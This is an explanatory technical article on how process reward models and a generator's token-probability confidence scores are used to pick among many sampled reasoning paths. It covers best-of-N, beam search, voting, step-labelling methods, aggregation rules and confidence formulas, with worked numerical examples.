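# Process reward models and model confidence as ways to choose between reasoning paths

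## Choosing among many reasoning paths: the task and the two kinds of score

Process reward models and confidence scores are two ways to choose between several solutions that a language model has written to the same problem. A process reward model (PRM) is a second, separately trained model that scores each step of a solution. A confidence score is calculated from the probabilities that the first model assigned to its own words as it wrote them, so it needs no second model. Developers use both in test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on answering a question instead of on training a larger model. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which combines parallel attempts with long written reasoning, reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Any system that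 makes parallel attempts must choose one final answer, and the benefit of the extra attempts depends on how well it chooses.

### How one model writes many solutions

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word, a digit or a symbol. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

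If the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same problem gives essentially the same solution every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Two runs then soon differ by a word, and because every later token depends on the text before it, one run may set up an equation where the other starts listing cases. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a 2024 report by Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush for the AI company Hugging Face, describes sampling from a small Llama model at a temperature of 0.8 because at 1.0 the model would switch to Chinese characters halfway through a solution.

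Each solution, complete or partial, is a reasoning path, and the model that writes it is the generator. A step is a unit of a path that a scorer can judge by itself, usually a line or a paragraph. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained their generator to put each step on its own line, which made its paths easy to split. Most generators don't separate their steps this way. *TRACES* (2026) lists four ways to split a path: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at points that depend on the model's uncertainty, or by prompting a model to split it. Splitting by paragraph is the most common, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of a step.

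How the reasoning is split into steps matters because a scorer can't sensibly judge a badly split step. *StepWiser* (2025) points out that splitting at double line breaks can separate an explanation from its equation. Splitting is even harder for models that think at length before they answer, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, because a developer cannot dictate the format of the thinking. *ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for test-time scaling, lists reliable step-splitting among its unsolved problems.

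### Three search procedures

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a score:

1. Sample N complete paths for the problem.
2. Score each finished path. *The score enters here, once.* If the scorer works step by step, an aggregation rule (the minimum, the product, the mean or the last step's score, for example) turns the step scores into one number.
3. Return the path with the highest score.

Beam search brings the score in much earlier. In Hugging Face's version, N is the number of candidates alive at any moment and M is the number of continuations that each survivor gets:

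1. Sample N different first steps.
2. Score every partial path. *The score enters here, at every round.*
3. Keep the N/M best partial paths and discard the rest.
4. Sample M possible next steps for each survivor, which brings the count back to N.
5. Repeat from item 2 until the paths end or reach a length limit.
6. Rank the finished paths and return the best. *The score enters again.*

With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four partial paths per round and tries four continuations of each. All sixteen candidates compete with each other, and this can go badly. When Hugging Face looked at the resulting trees, a single step with a very high score was often enough to make the whole search collapse onto one line of reasoning. Diverse verifier tree search is their remedy:

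1. Divide the budget into N/M separate subtrees.
2. Within each subtree, score the candidate first steps and keep only the best. *The score enters here.*
3. Sample M next steps from the one just kept, score them, and again keep only the best. *The score enters here, at every round.*
4. Repeat item 3 until the paths end or reach a length limit.
5. Rank the finished paths from all subtrees and return the best. *The score enters again.*

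A high-scoring step can now displace other steps only within its own subtree, so with N = 16 and M = 4, four separate lines of reasoning remain at the end.

Best-of-N scores only finished reasoning paths, so a bad score can affect only the final choice. Both tree searches score paths that are still being written, and a low score removes a path that might still have reached a correct answer. The tree searches also need a generator that can continue from a given piece of text, which some commercial services do not allow.

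### Voting, and the ceiling above every selector

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, chooses an answer without any score. It samples many paths and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct reasoning paths, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per problem from Google's PaLM-540B, voting raised accuracy on the grade-school math problems of the GSM8K benchmark from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

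Voting requires answers that software can compare. This takes some care even in mathematics, because a program that compares strings would count $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$ as two candidates, although they are the same number. An essay or a long proof may have no final answer to compare, in which case voting can't be used.

Score-weighted voting combines the two ideas by adding up the scores of the paths that reach each answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, illustrate the potential gain with a hypothetical problem that has two possible answers and a generator that is right 60% of the time. A plain vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, while a vote that gives correct paths twice the weight needs fewer than ten.

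Weighting votes by a score does not always improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability PaLM gave to the whole path, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than the plain count. The weights made little difference because the adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for every path.

Weighted voting can also choose a wrong answer when the highest-scoring path is right. In an example from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four paths out of five give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a score of 2. Best-of-N returns the right answer, but weighted voting returns the wrong one, 4 to 2. Sampling more paths would not help if the proportions stayed the same. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows more generally that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of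 voting, weighted or not, converges to a limit. That limit depends only on the generator and, for weighted voting, on the reward model (the model that supplies the scores). Roughly, weighting raises the limit if right paths get higher scores than wrong ones on average.

The ceiling for all these methods is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N paths reaches the right answer. A selector only picks among answers that are already there. If all N paths are wrong, the best scorer in the world returns a wrong answer. (For a tree search, the paths that count are those that survive to the end. The score has already influenced which ones these are, so the ceiling can differ from that of N independent samples.)

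Researchers usually estimate the figure from a larger pool. If a generator writes $n$ paths for a problem and $c$ of them are right, then the chance that a random set of $k$ contains at least one right path is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which they average over problems. With ten paths, two of them right, a random three will include a right one with probability 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

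Pass@N can rise substantially while the accuracy of the selected answers barely improves. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition-style questions. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@N rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or reward models selected the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

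Majority voting sets the practical minimum. Nothing guarantees that a scorer will do better than voting, but voting costs nothing once the paths exist, so a scorer that does worse has no reason to be there (at least where answers can be counted). Plenty have done worse. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, reports tests with eight paths per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, averaged over seven benchmarks:

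| Way of choosing among eight paths | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three open PRMs, across three aggregation rules | 66.6% to 69.4% |
| Majority voting | 70.2% |
| Pass@8, the ceiling | 77.5% |

A perfect selector would have scored 7.3 points higher than voting, but these PRMs scored lower. On GSM8K alone, a perfect selector would have gained 1.3 points over voting, which is too small a gap to tell a good scorer from a mediocre one.

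PRMs can outperform majority voting, however. Lightman and colleagues tested a generator and reward models built on GPT-4 with questions from recent American science and mathematics exams. When choosing among 100 paths, their PRM got 72.9% right, compared with 61.3% for majority voting.

### What the scores are

A **process reward model** (PRM) reads the problem and the path and gives a score after each step. It learns from steps labelled by people or automatic procedures. If a solution makes a sign error in its third line, a good PRM gives the first two lines high scores and the third a low one. Lightman and colleagues treat the score as the probability that the step is correct, while Hugging Face treats it as the probability that the path will eventually reach the right answer. These probabilities can differ, since a generator may correct an earlier mistake or take a correct step that doesn't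 help it reach the answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) observe in *Know What You Don't Know* that the chance of eventual success also depends on which generator continues the path, and a PRM does not receive that information.

An **outcome reward model** (ORM) is also a separate model, but its training labels record only whether the final answer was right, and it gives one score to the whole path. A program can produce these labels by checking final answers, so nobody has to read the working. However, a path that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets the same label as a sound one, and the score doesn't show where a solution went wrong. In the exam test above, the ORM of Lightman and colleagues scored 63.8%, not far above voting.

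**Confidence scores.** A confidence score measures how concentrated the generator's probability is on a few tokens at each position, and is usually averaged over the path. One widely used version, self-certainty, measures how far the generator's probabilities are from an even spread over all tokens. These scores take little extra compute because the generator already has to calculate the probabilities. However, according to Smirnov and colleagues, most commercial providers return only the text, without the probabilities needed for scoring. A more basic concern is that a confidence score measures the generator's certainty about each next token, which can be high even when the argument is wrong.

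Two related measures are easy to confuse with the confidence score. One is stated confidence, which a developer gets by asking the generator to rate its own solution in words or numbers. The other is the output of an internal-state probe, a small trained network that uses the generator's internal signals to predict whether a step or path is right.

### Ranking paths for one problem

A score can look excellent on paper and be useless for selection. Zhou and colleagues show this with a toy case of two problems and ten paths for each:

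| | Right paths | Wrong paths | Score of every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard problem | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right path outscores a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Pooling all twenty paths gives 100 right–wrong pairs. The right path scores higher in 81 of them, 18 are ties, and the wrong path scores higher in one, for an AUROC of 0.9. Within each problem, though, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score perfectly separates the easy problem from the hard one but does not separate right paths from wrong ones within either, so best-of-N with this score would do only as well as picking a path at random.

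Selection depends on within-question ranking, which is how well a score separates right from wrong paths for the same problem. Best-of-N and beam search use only the order of the scores, as Park and colleagues note, so a score of 0.8 doesn't have to mean an 80% chance of being right. Calibration, the match between scores and actual chances of being right, matters for other tasks, such as deciding how many paths to generate for each problem.

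A better calibrated confidence score can be worse at choosing between paths. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared several ways of measuring confidence in nine open models on four benchmarks. The best calibrated method asked the model for a 0 or 1, and its average gap between confidence and observed accuracy was 0.005 after a standard rescaling. It was also the worst at telling right from wrong paths for the same question, ranking the right path first in 52.2% of pairs. P(True), which uses the probability the model assigns to the token "1" in response to the same request, had a calibration gap of 0.030 but ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly and improved weighted voting the most.

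Scores that need no extra prompt have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested them on mathematics and science questions with five reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families. Self-certainty averaged 0.615 at ranking paths within a question and 0.733 at ranking questions by how often the model got them right (0.5 is chance for both). For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question figure was 0.529. Part of the gap comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which raise only the second figure. When Zhou and colleagues removed these questions, the difference for self-certainty was no longer statistically clear. Even so, 0.615 is weak evidence for choosing a path. Pooling paths from different questions can hide this weakness, because about 99% of the right–wrong pairs in a typical pool come from different questions.

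Stated confidence has done better in at least one test. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) held question difficulty constant and found that four models' stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks used agent tasks instead of question answering.

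## Scoring each step with a process reward model

Developers make a PRM by splitting sample paths into steps, labelling each step, training a language model to predict the labels, and choosing a rule for combining the step scores of a new path. The labels matter most because a PRM can only learn to predict what they measure, and common labelling methods measure different things.

Reasoning paths are usually split into steps by a crude rule. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, split its training paths at every double line break. A PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so a single pass over a finished path yields all the step scores.

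### Human labels and the 2023 result

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label the steps in solutions to MATH problems, written by a generator built on GPT-4. The labellers saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one approach. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and positive if it also made progress. Every other step was negative, so a correct step could be negative if its computation was hard to check. For most of the project, labelling stopped at the first negative step.

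Labels on obvious mistakes do little to improve a PRM. The team therefore looked for solutions that its current PRM scored highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. Labelling took ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM between rounds. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient. This selection also skewed the dataset towards wrong answers, so only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

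To test the PRM, the team sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of training. Best-of-N with the PRM solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions per problem rose.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and came from ordinary random samples, while the PRM's consisted mostly of deliberately chosen failures. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with models that had used about 200 times less compute in pretraining. The large PRM took the place of the human labellers, and three kinds of small reward model learned from identical solutions:

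- One received a label for each step, up to the first mistake.
- One received a single label for the whole path, which was positive only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- One received a single label from a check of the final answer.

Step labels gave the best selection among 500 paths at every amount of training data. Whole-path labels from the large PRM also worked better than final-answer checks, presumably because the PRM could reject a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. These results are better evidence for step labels than the headline figures are. An earlier study of grade-school problems by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found little difference between training on step labels and training on final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attributed that to the study's small number of step labels.

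These results are now dated, since they come from a single 2023 generator and a benchmark that today's strongest models nearly saturate. But they made PRMs a standard tool and PRM800K a standard training set.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labelling is slow and expensive, especially for advanced mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with computation. Their procedure needs only problems with known answers:

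1. Cut a path off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a language model, called the completer, write N continuations from that point to a final answer.
3. Count how many of the N answers are right. Call this number $c$.
4. Turn the count into a label.

The label can be hard or soft:

$$y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } c=0\end{cases}\qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{c}{N}$$

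If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Researchers call this method Monte Carlo estimation because it estimates a probability by random sampling.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, using a 7-billion-parameter completer to generate eight continuations per step. This takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step path needs 80 continuations. Later methods need less because they search for the first error instead of testing every step. One of them is OmegaPRM, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a divide-and-conquer tree search.

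To check the labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps, but more continuations made them less accurate.

Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer still reaches the right answer one time in ten. The chance that at least one continuation succeeds is $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, with four continuations and 57% with eight, so sampling more continuations gets more wrong steps labeled "good". Hard problems produce the opposite error. If a step is correct but the completer can finish the problem only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases, and the step gets a label of 0.

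Soft labels avoid the first problem, and in the same check they came closer to the human labels as N grew. But they still depend on the completer, which points to a deeper difference between continuation labels and human labels.

### A correct step and a promising prefix

Human labels record whether a step is correct, while continuation labels record whether a particular completer can still reach the right answer from there. The two can disagree in either direction:

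| | Completer often reaches the right answer | Completer rarely reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| **Step is correct** | Ordinary progress | A hard problem, or a valid step towards a dead end |
| **Step is wrong** | A slip that the completer later repairs or that cancels out | An ordinary mistake |

The chance of success is

$$V_t = P(\text{right final answer}\mid \text{problem, steps } 1 \text{ to } t,\ \text{completer}),$$

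which a stronger completer can raise without any change to the path.

The Qwen team reserves the name PRM for models that judge correctness and calls a model that estimates $V_t$ a value model. Most of the literature calls both PRMs, so users can't tell from the name what a score means. A value estimate suits a search, where a correct step that leads nowhere is a poor one to extend, as the Qwen team acknowledges. Finding the mistake in a finished solution requires a judgment of correctness.

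### A language model as judge

The Qwen team also tried a cheaper alternative to human labellers, prompting Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to check each solution paragraph by paragraph and stop at the first error. It then ran two tests to compare PRMs trained on different labels. The first was best-of-8 selection on seven benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generating the solutions. The second was ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that accepts every solution scores zero.

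| Source of the step labels | Training paths | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than any of the four PRMs. The best-of-8 scores span only 1.6 points, so they are weak evidence about which labels are best. The differences on ProcessBench are large, and the PRM trained on human labels scores well above the others even though its dataset is the smallest.

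Only the two Qwen rows use the same paths, so they give the cleanest comparison. The judge's labels were 6.4 points better than continuation labels for finding errors and 0.6 points worse for selecting answers. The weakness of continuation labels is clearest on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, where the PRM trained on Qwen's continuation labels accepted only 54.4% of fully correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This fits the calculation above, in which correct steps on hard problems get a label of 0 because the completer cannot finish the solution.

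According to the Qwen team, a PRM that is worse at finding errors can be slightly better at best-of-8 because best-of-N counts only the final answer. Its annotators found faulty steps in many of the generator's correct-answer solutions, and the share was larger on harder problems. A PRM that gives a path a lower score for such a step may cause a correct answer to be rejected, and a PRM trained on continuation labels is less likely to lower the score.

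This may also help explain an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, whose test was also best-of-N and who found that their automatic labels beat PRM800K at selecting MATH solutions. The other reasons they offered are that PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models they were testing, and that their dataset was four times larger.

To address this, the Qwen team combined continuations with the judge, keeping a path only if both methods placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 paths remained, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team used this method for its released PRMs. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.5 and beat majority voting by 1.4 points in the best-of-8 test. But the filter discards paths on which the two methods disagree, and these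 may include some of the most instructive cases.

Two 2026 methods get their labels from formal logic instead. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of reasoning that a symbolic prover has confirmed. They insert one error at a chosen step, check that the step is now invalid, and recompute the later steps as if the false statement were true, so they know for certain where the first error is.

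With these labels, the average best-of-8 score on seven logic benchmarks rose from 0.528 to 0.591 for paths from Llama-3.1-8B. Transfer to mathematics was weak, as F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to only 19.2, far below the scores of the PRMs in the table. Chi and Wang point out that the errors in their data come from templates, which may not cover the mistakes that language models make in open-ended reasoning.

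### Training on the labels

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. The Qwen team replaced the model's next-token prediction layer with a small network that outputs a single number. Wang and colleagues kept the original output and trained the model to predict one of two special tokens after each step, meaning "has potential" and "no potential". The probability of the "has potential" token is the step's score.

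In both cases, training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy between scores and labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write the loss for one path as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\Big[z_t\log r_t+(1-z_t)\log(1-r_t)\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$, $z_t$ is the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and $T'$ is the first wrong step, or the last step if all are correct. Most PRMs follow this convention and ignore everything after the first error. An ORM uses the same formula with a single term for the whole path.

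Suppose the first two steps of a path are correct and the third is wrong. If the PRM scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.7)/3, or about 0.23. If it scores the wrong step 0.95 instead, the loss rises to about 1.11. Confident mistakes therefore increase the loss most, and training corrects them most strongly.

With soft labels, the Qwen team minimised the squared difference between score and label. Soft and hard labels worked about equally well on unfiltered data, and Wang and colleagues, who also used unfiltered labels, saw no substantial difference either. After the agreement filter, hard labels were clearly better. The Qwen team attributes this to the many correct steps with a soft label below 1, which make correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart. The team also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed before a step counted as correct.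 Requiring only one worked best, and every stricter threshold made the PRM worse.

Some developers instead train the model on comparisons between steps. In the version that Zheng and colleagues describe, the model gives raw scores $f(u)$ and $f(v)$ to two candidate steps. The predicted probability that $u$ is better is $\sigma(f(u)-f(v))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the model learns which step should rank higher, its scores can't naturally be read as probabilities that a step is correct, which matters for some of the aggregation rules below.

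### PRMs that write a check first

The PRMs described so far are discriminative, meaning they output a number directly. A generative PRM writes its verdict as text, usually after writing out a check of the reasoning. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one generative PRM that labels each step "correct" or "incorrect" and then gives an overall verdict, and another that writes a rationale before each step's verdict.

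Best-of-N still needs a number, which comes from the probabilities of the verdict tokens:

$$r=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}.$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The written check varies between runs, so developers can sample several and average the scores. Lee and colleagues used 16 checks per path in their mathematics tests.

Generative PRMs learn from examples of good checks, which almost nobody has written by hand. Lee and colleagues had a strong reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write checks of solutions whose labels they already knew. They discarded every check whose verdicts disagreed with the labels and trained their PRM on the rest.

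Verifiers that write out their checks are attractive mainly because a model that can already reason needs few step labels to become one. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) presents ThinkPRM, which was trained on 8,000 step labels, about 1% of those in PRM800K. It was better at finding errors on ProcessBench than discriminative PRMs trained on about 100 times more data. *GenPRM* (2025) adds program code to the written check, so the verifier can test calculations by running the code. GenPRM was trained on 23,000 examples, and with extra computation for checking, its 7-billion-parameter version was a better verifier than the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM.

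That extra computation is the main drawback. A discriminative PRM scores a path in one pass, while a generative PRM may write several long texts for each candidate. Lee and colleagues tested 14 domains and found generative PRMs uncompetitive, so the advantage may not carry over to other subjects.

### From step scores to a path score

Suppose a PRM scores two paths of four steps each. Path A gets 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.92, and path B gets 0.80, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.75. A has three strong steps and one that is probably wrong, while B is moderately good throughout. The choice between them depends on the aggregation rule:

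| Rule | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.75 | B |
| Product | 0.315 | 0.384 | B |
| Mean | 0.793 | 0.788 | A |
| Last step | 0.92 | 0.75 | A |

**Minimum** scores a path by its lowest-scoring step. This suits a proof, where one invalid step breaks the argument. But the score doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful, and a single mistakenly low step score can give a good path a low score.

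**Product** assumes that each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that all the earlier steps were. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, set out the reasoning. Let $h_t$ be the probability that the path first goes wrong at step $t$, given that it was sound until then. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a path of $T$ steps never goes wrong is

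$$S_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

Zhang and colleagues train their PRM so that its scores have this meaning. Training raises $S_T$ for paths with right answers. For paths with wrong answers, it lowers $S_T$ and raises the probability that the first error lies at the labelled step. For an ordinary PRM, the product is only an approximation. The product also favours short paths. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.82 after ten steps and 0.55 after thirty.

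Taking the **mean** of the step scores assumes that good steps can make up for a bad one. That is hard to defend in mathematics, where correct steps do not fix a false one. The longer the path, the less one low score affects the mean.

**Last step** assumes that the final score takes the whole path into account. This makes sense if each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. In that case, path A's chance fell to 40% after the third step and recovered to 92% after the fourth, perhaps because the generator corrected itself, so the earlier dip no longer matters. If each score is instead the probability that its step is correct, the 0.92 applies only to the fourth step, and the third is still probably wrong.

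The best rule should therefore depend on the labels. The Qwen team recommends using the last score for PRMs trained on continuations, and the product or minimum for those trained on human or judge labels. Multiplying continuation estimates makes little sense because they all estimate the chance of the same future event, not separate risks.

The team's results only partly support this. For its PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, the last score gave 65.4% in the best-of-8 test, against 64.3% for the product. For RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, another PRM trained on continuations, the product beat the last score by 1.8 points. For nine of the eleven PRMs tested, the choice among minimum, product and last score changed accuracy by less than two points. Lightman and colleagues found a similarly small difference, with 78.2% for the product and 77.6% for the minimum, and Lee and colleagues report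 only marginal differences. The source of a PRM's training labels is a sensible guide to which rule to try first, but the choice of rule rarely determines whether the PRM works well.

Four of the open PRMs that the Qwen team examined gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of paths. The final step usually contains the answer, so although the minimum rule uses every step, it often makes these PRMs behave like ORMs, with scores that depend mostly on the answer.

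### Learning step scores from final answers

Checking a final answer takes very little work, so it would be convenient to train a PRM from that one label per path. The difficulty is working out which step caused a failure, a problem known as credit assignment. Sampling continuations is one solution, but it takes a lot of compute. Implicit PRMs are instead trained so that the sum of their step scores matches the outcome. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that this gives every step equal credit or blame, whichever one was at fault.

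Their alternative, learnable credit assignment, applies the idea behind the minimum rule during training. The model outputs $p_t$, the probability that the path contains an error by the end of step $t$. A pooling formula combines these into one error probability for the path, and training compares that with whether the final answer is correct. Jia and colleagues tried using the largest $p_t$, since one error is enough to make a path wrong, but the model soon turned into an ORM that gave a useful prediction only at the last step. At that step its input includes the whole path, so it can predict the outcome without learning anything about the earlier steps.

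They therefore use a weighted average that favours the steps with high error probabilities but never ignores the others:

$$\hat p=w_1p_1+\dots+w_Tp_T,\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\exp(p_1/\alpha)+\dots+\exp(p_T/\alpha)}.$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain mean is 0.37 and the maximum is 0.9. The formula gives 0.52 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.87 with $\alpha = 0.2$. As the error probability the model assigns to a step rises, that step receives more of the weight, and so more of the blame. The model therefore learns to assign blame and to recognise errors at the same time.

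Jia and colleagues trained a PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* paths without the step labels. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, it reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for training on continuation labels and 38.1 for the best competing method. The narrow lead over that method should be treated with some caution, because the team chose $\alpha$ by its score on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which is included in the average. On the other three parts, their PRM averaged 37.3 and the competing method 36.2. The lead was much larger when they started from a smaller Llama model.

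The method still performs worse than training on human step labels, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The Qwen team's PRM, trained on PRM800K from the same starting model, scored 56.5. Part of the gap may arise because the method labels paths by their final answers, and a path can reach the right answer despite a faulty step. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving whole-path labels from PRM800K's human step labels. Their method then performed nearly as well as a PRM trained on every step label. That result used $\alpha = 0.2$, whereas the main experiments used 1.0. Choosing $\alpha$ by how well the PRM finds errors requires at least some solutions with labelled steps.

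## Scoring a path by the generator's own confidence

A confidence score uses the probabilities that the generator computes as it writes, so unlike a PRM, it needs no step labels. Some formulas for the score use only the probability of each chosen token, and others use the whole distribution. The formula affects which paths score highly, and how a developer uses the scores affects which path is chosen.

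### The formulas

Write $p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$ for the probability of the token $y_i$ that appears at position $i$, given the problem $x$ and the tokens before it. The **average log-probability** of a path with $n$ tokens is

$$\text{AvgLogP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more confidence. Without the division by $n$, each extra token would lower the total, and the shortest path would usually win. **Perplexity** expresses the same quantity in other units:

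$$\text{Perplexity}=\exp(-\text{AvgLogP}).$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the generator gave every token in the path a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means that the average uncertainty per token was the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Suppose a path has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Its average log-probability is −0.34 (all examples here use natural logarithms), and its perplexity is 1.41. Some researchers instead use the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.71 here, and call it the response probability. All three measures rank any set of paths the same way, so best-of-N picks the same path with each.

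Two other formulas also count the tokens that the software did not pick. Let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_{ij}$ the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. The **entropy** at position $i$ is

$$H_i=-\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Low entropy therefore means high confidence, and a path's score is its average entropy with the sign reversed.

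Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a different measure:

$$\text{Self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\,(V\,p_{ij}).$$

This score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an even spread over the vocabulary and the generator's own distribution, averaged over the path. The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when the generator's distribution is even and has no upper limit.

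### Same token, different certainty

Imagine a vocabulary of four tokens and two positions at which the software picks the first token:

| | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.29, 0.005, 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen token | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Self-certainty | 0.43 | 1.66 |

For the left column, self-certainty is −(ln 2.8 + 3 ln 0.4)/4 = 0.43. For the right column, it is −(ln 2.8 + ln 1.16 + 2 ln 0.02)/4 = 1.66. Average log-probability and perplexity are the same for both positions because the chosen token has the same probability in each.

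The higher self-certainty on the right comes entirely from the two tokens with a probability of 0.005, which add 0.98 each. Self-certainty rises steeply as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero, and it responds much less to the gap between the leading tokens. The distribution (0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001) has two equally likely leading tokens, yet its self-certainty is 2.42, higher than the 2.08 for (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), which strongly favours one token. By entropy, the second distribution is the more certain one, at 0.17 compared with 0.71 for the first.

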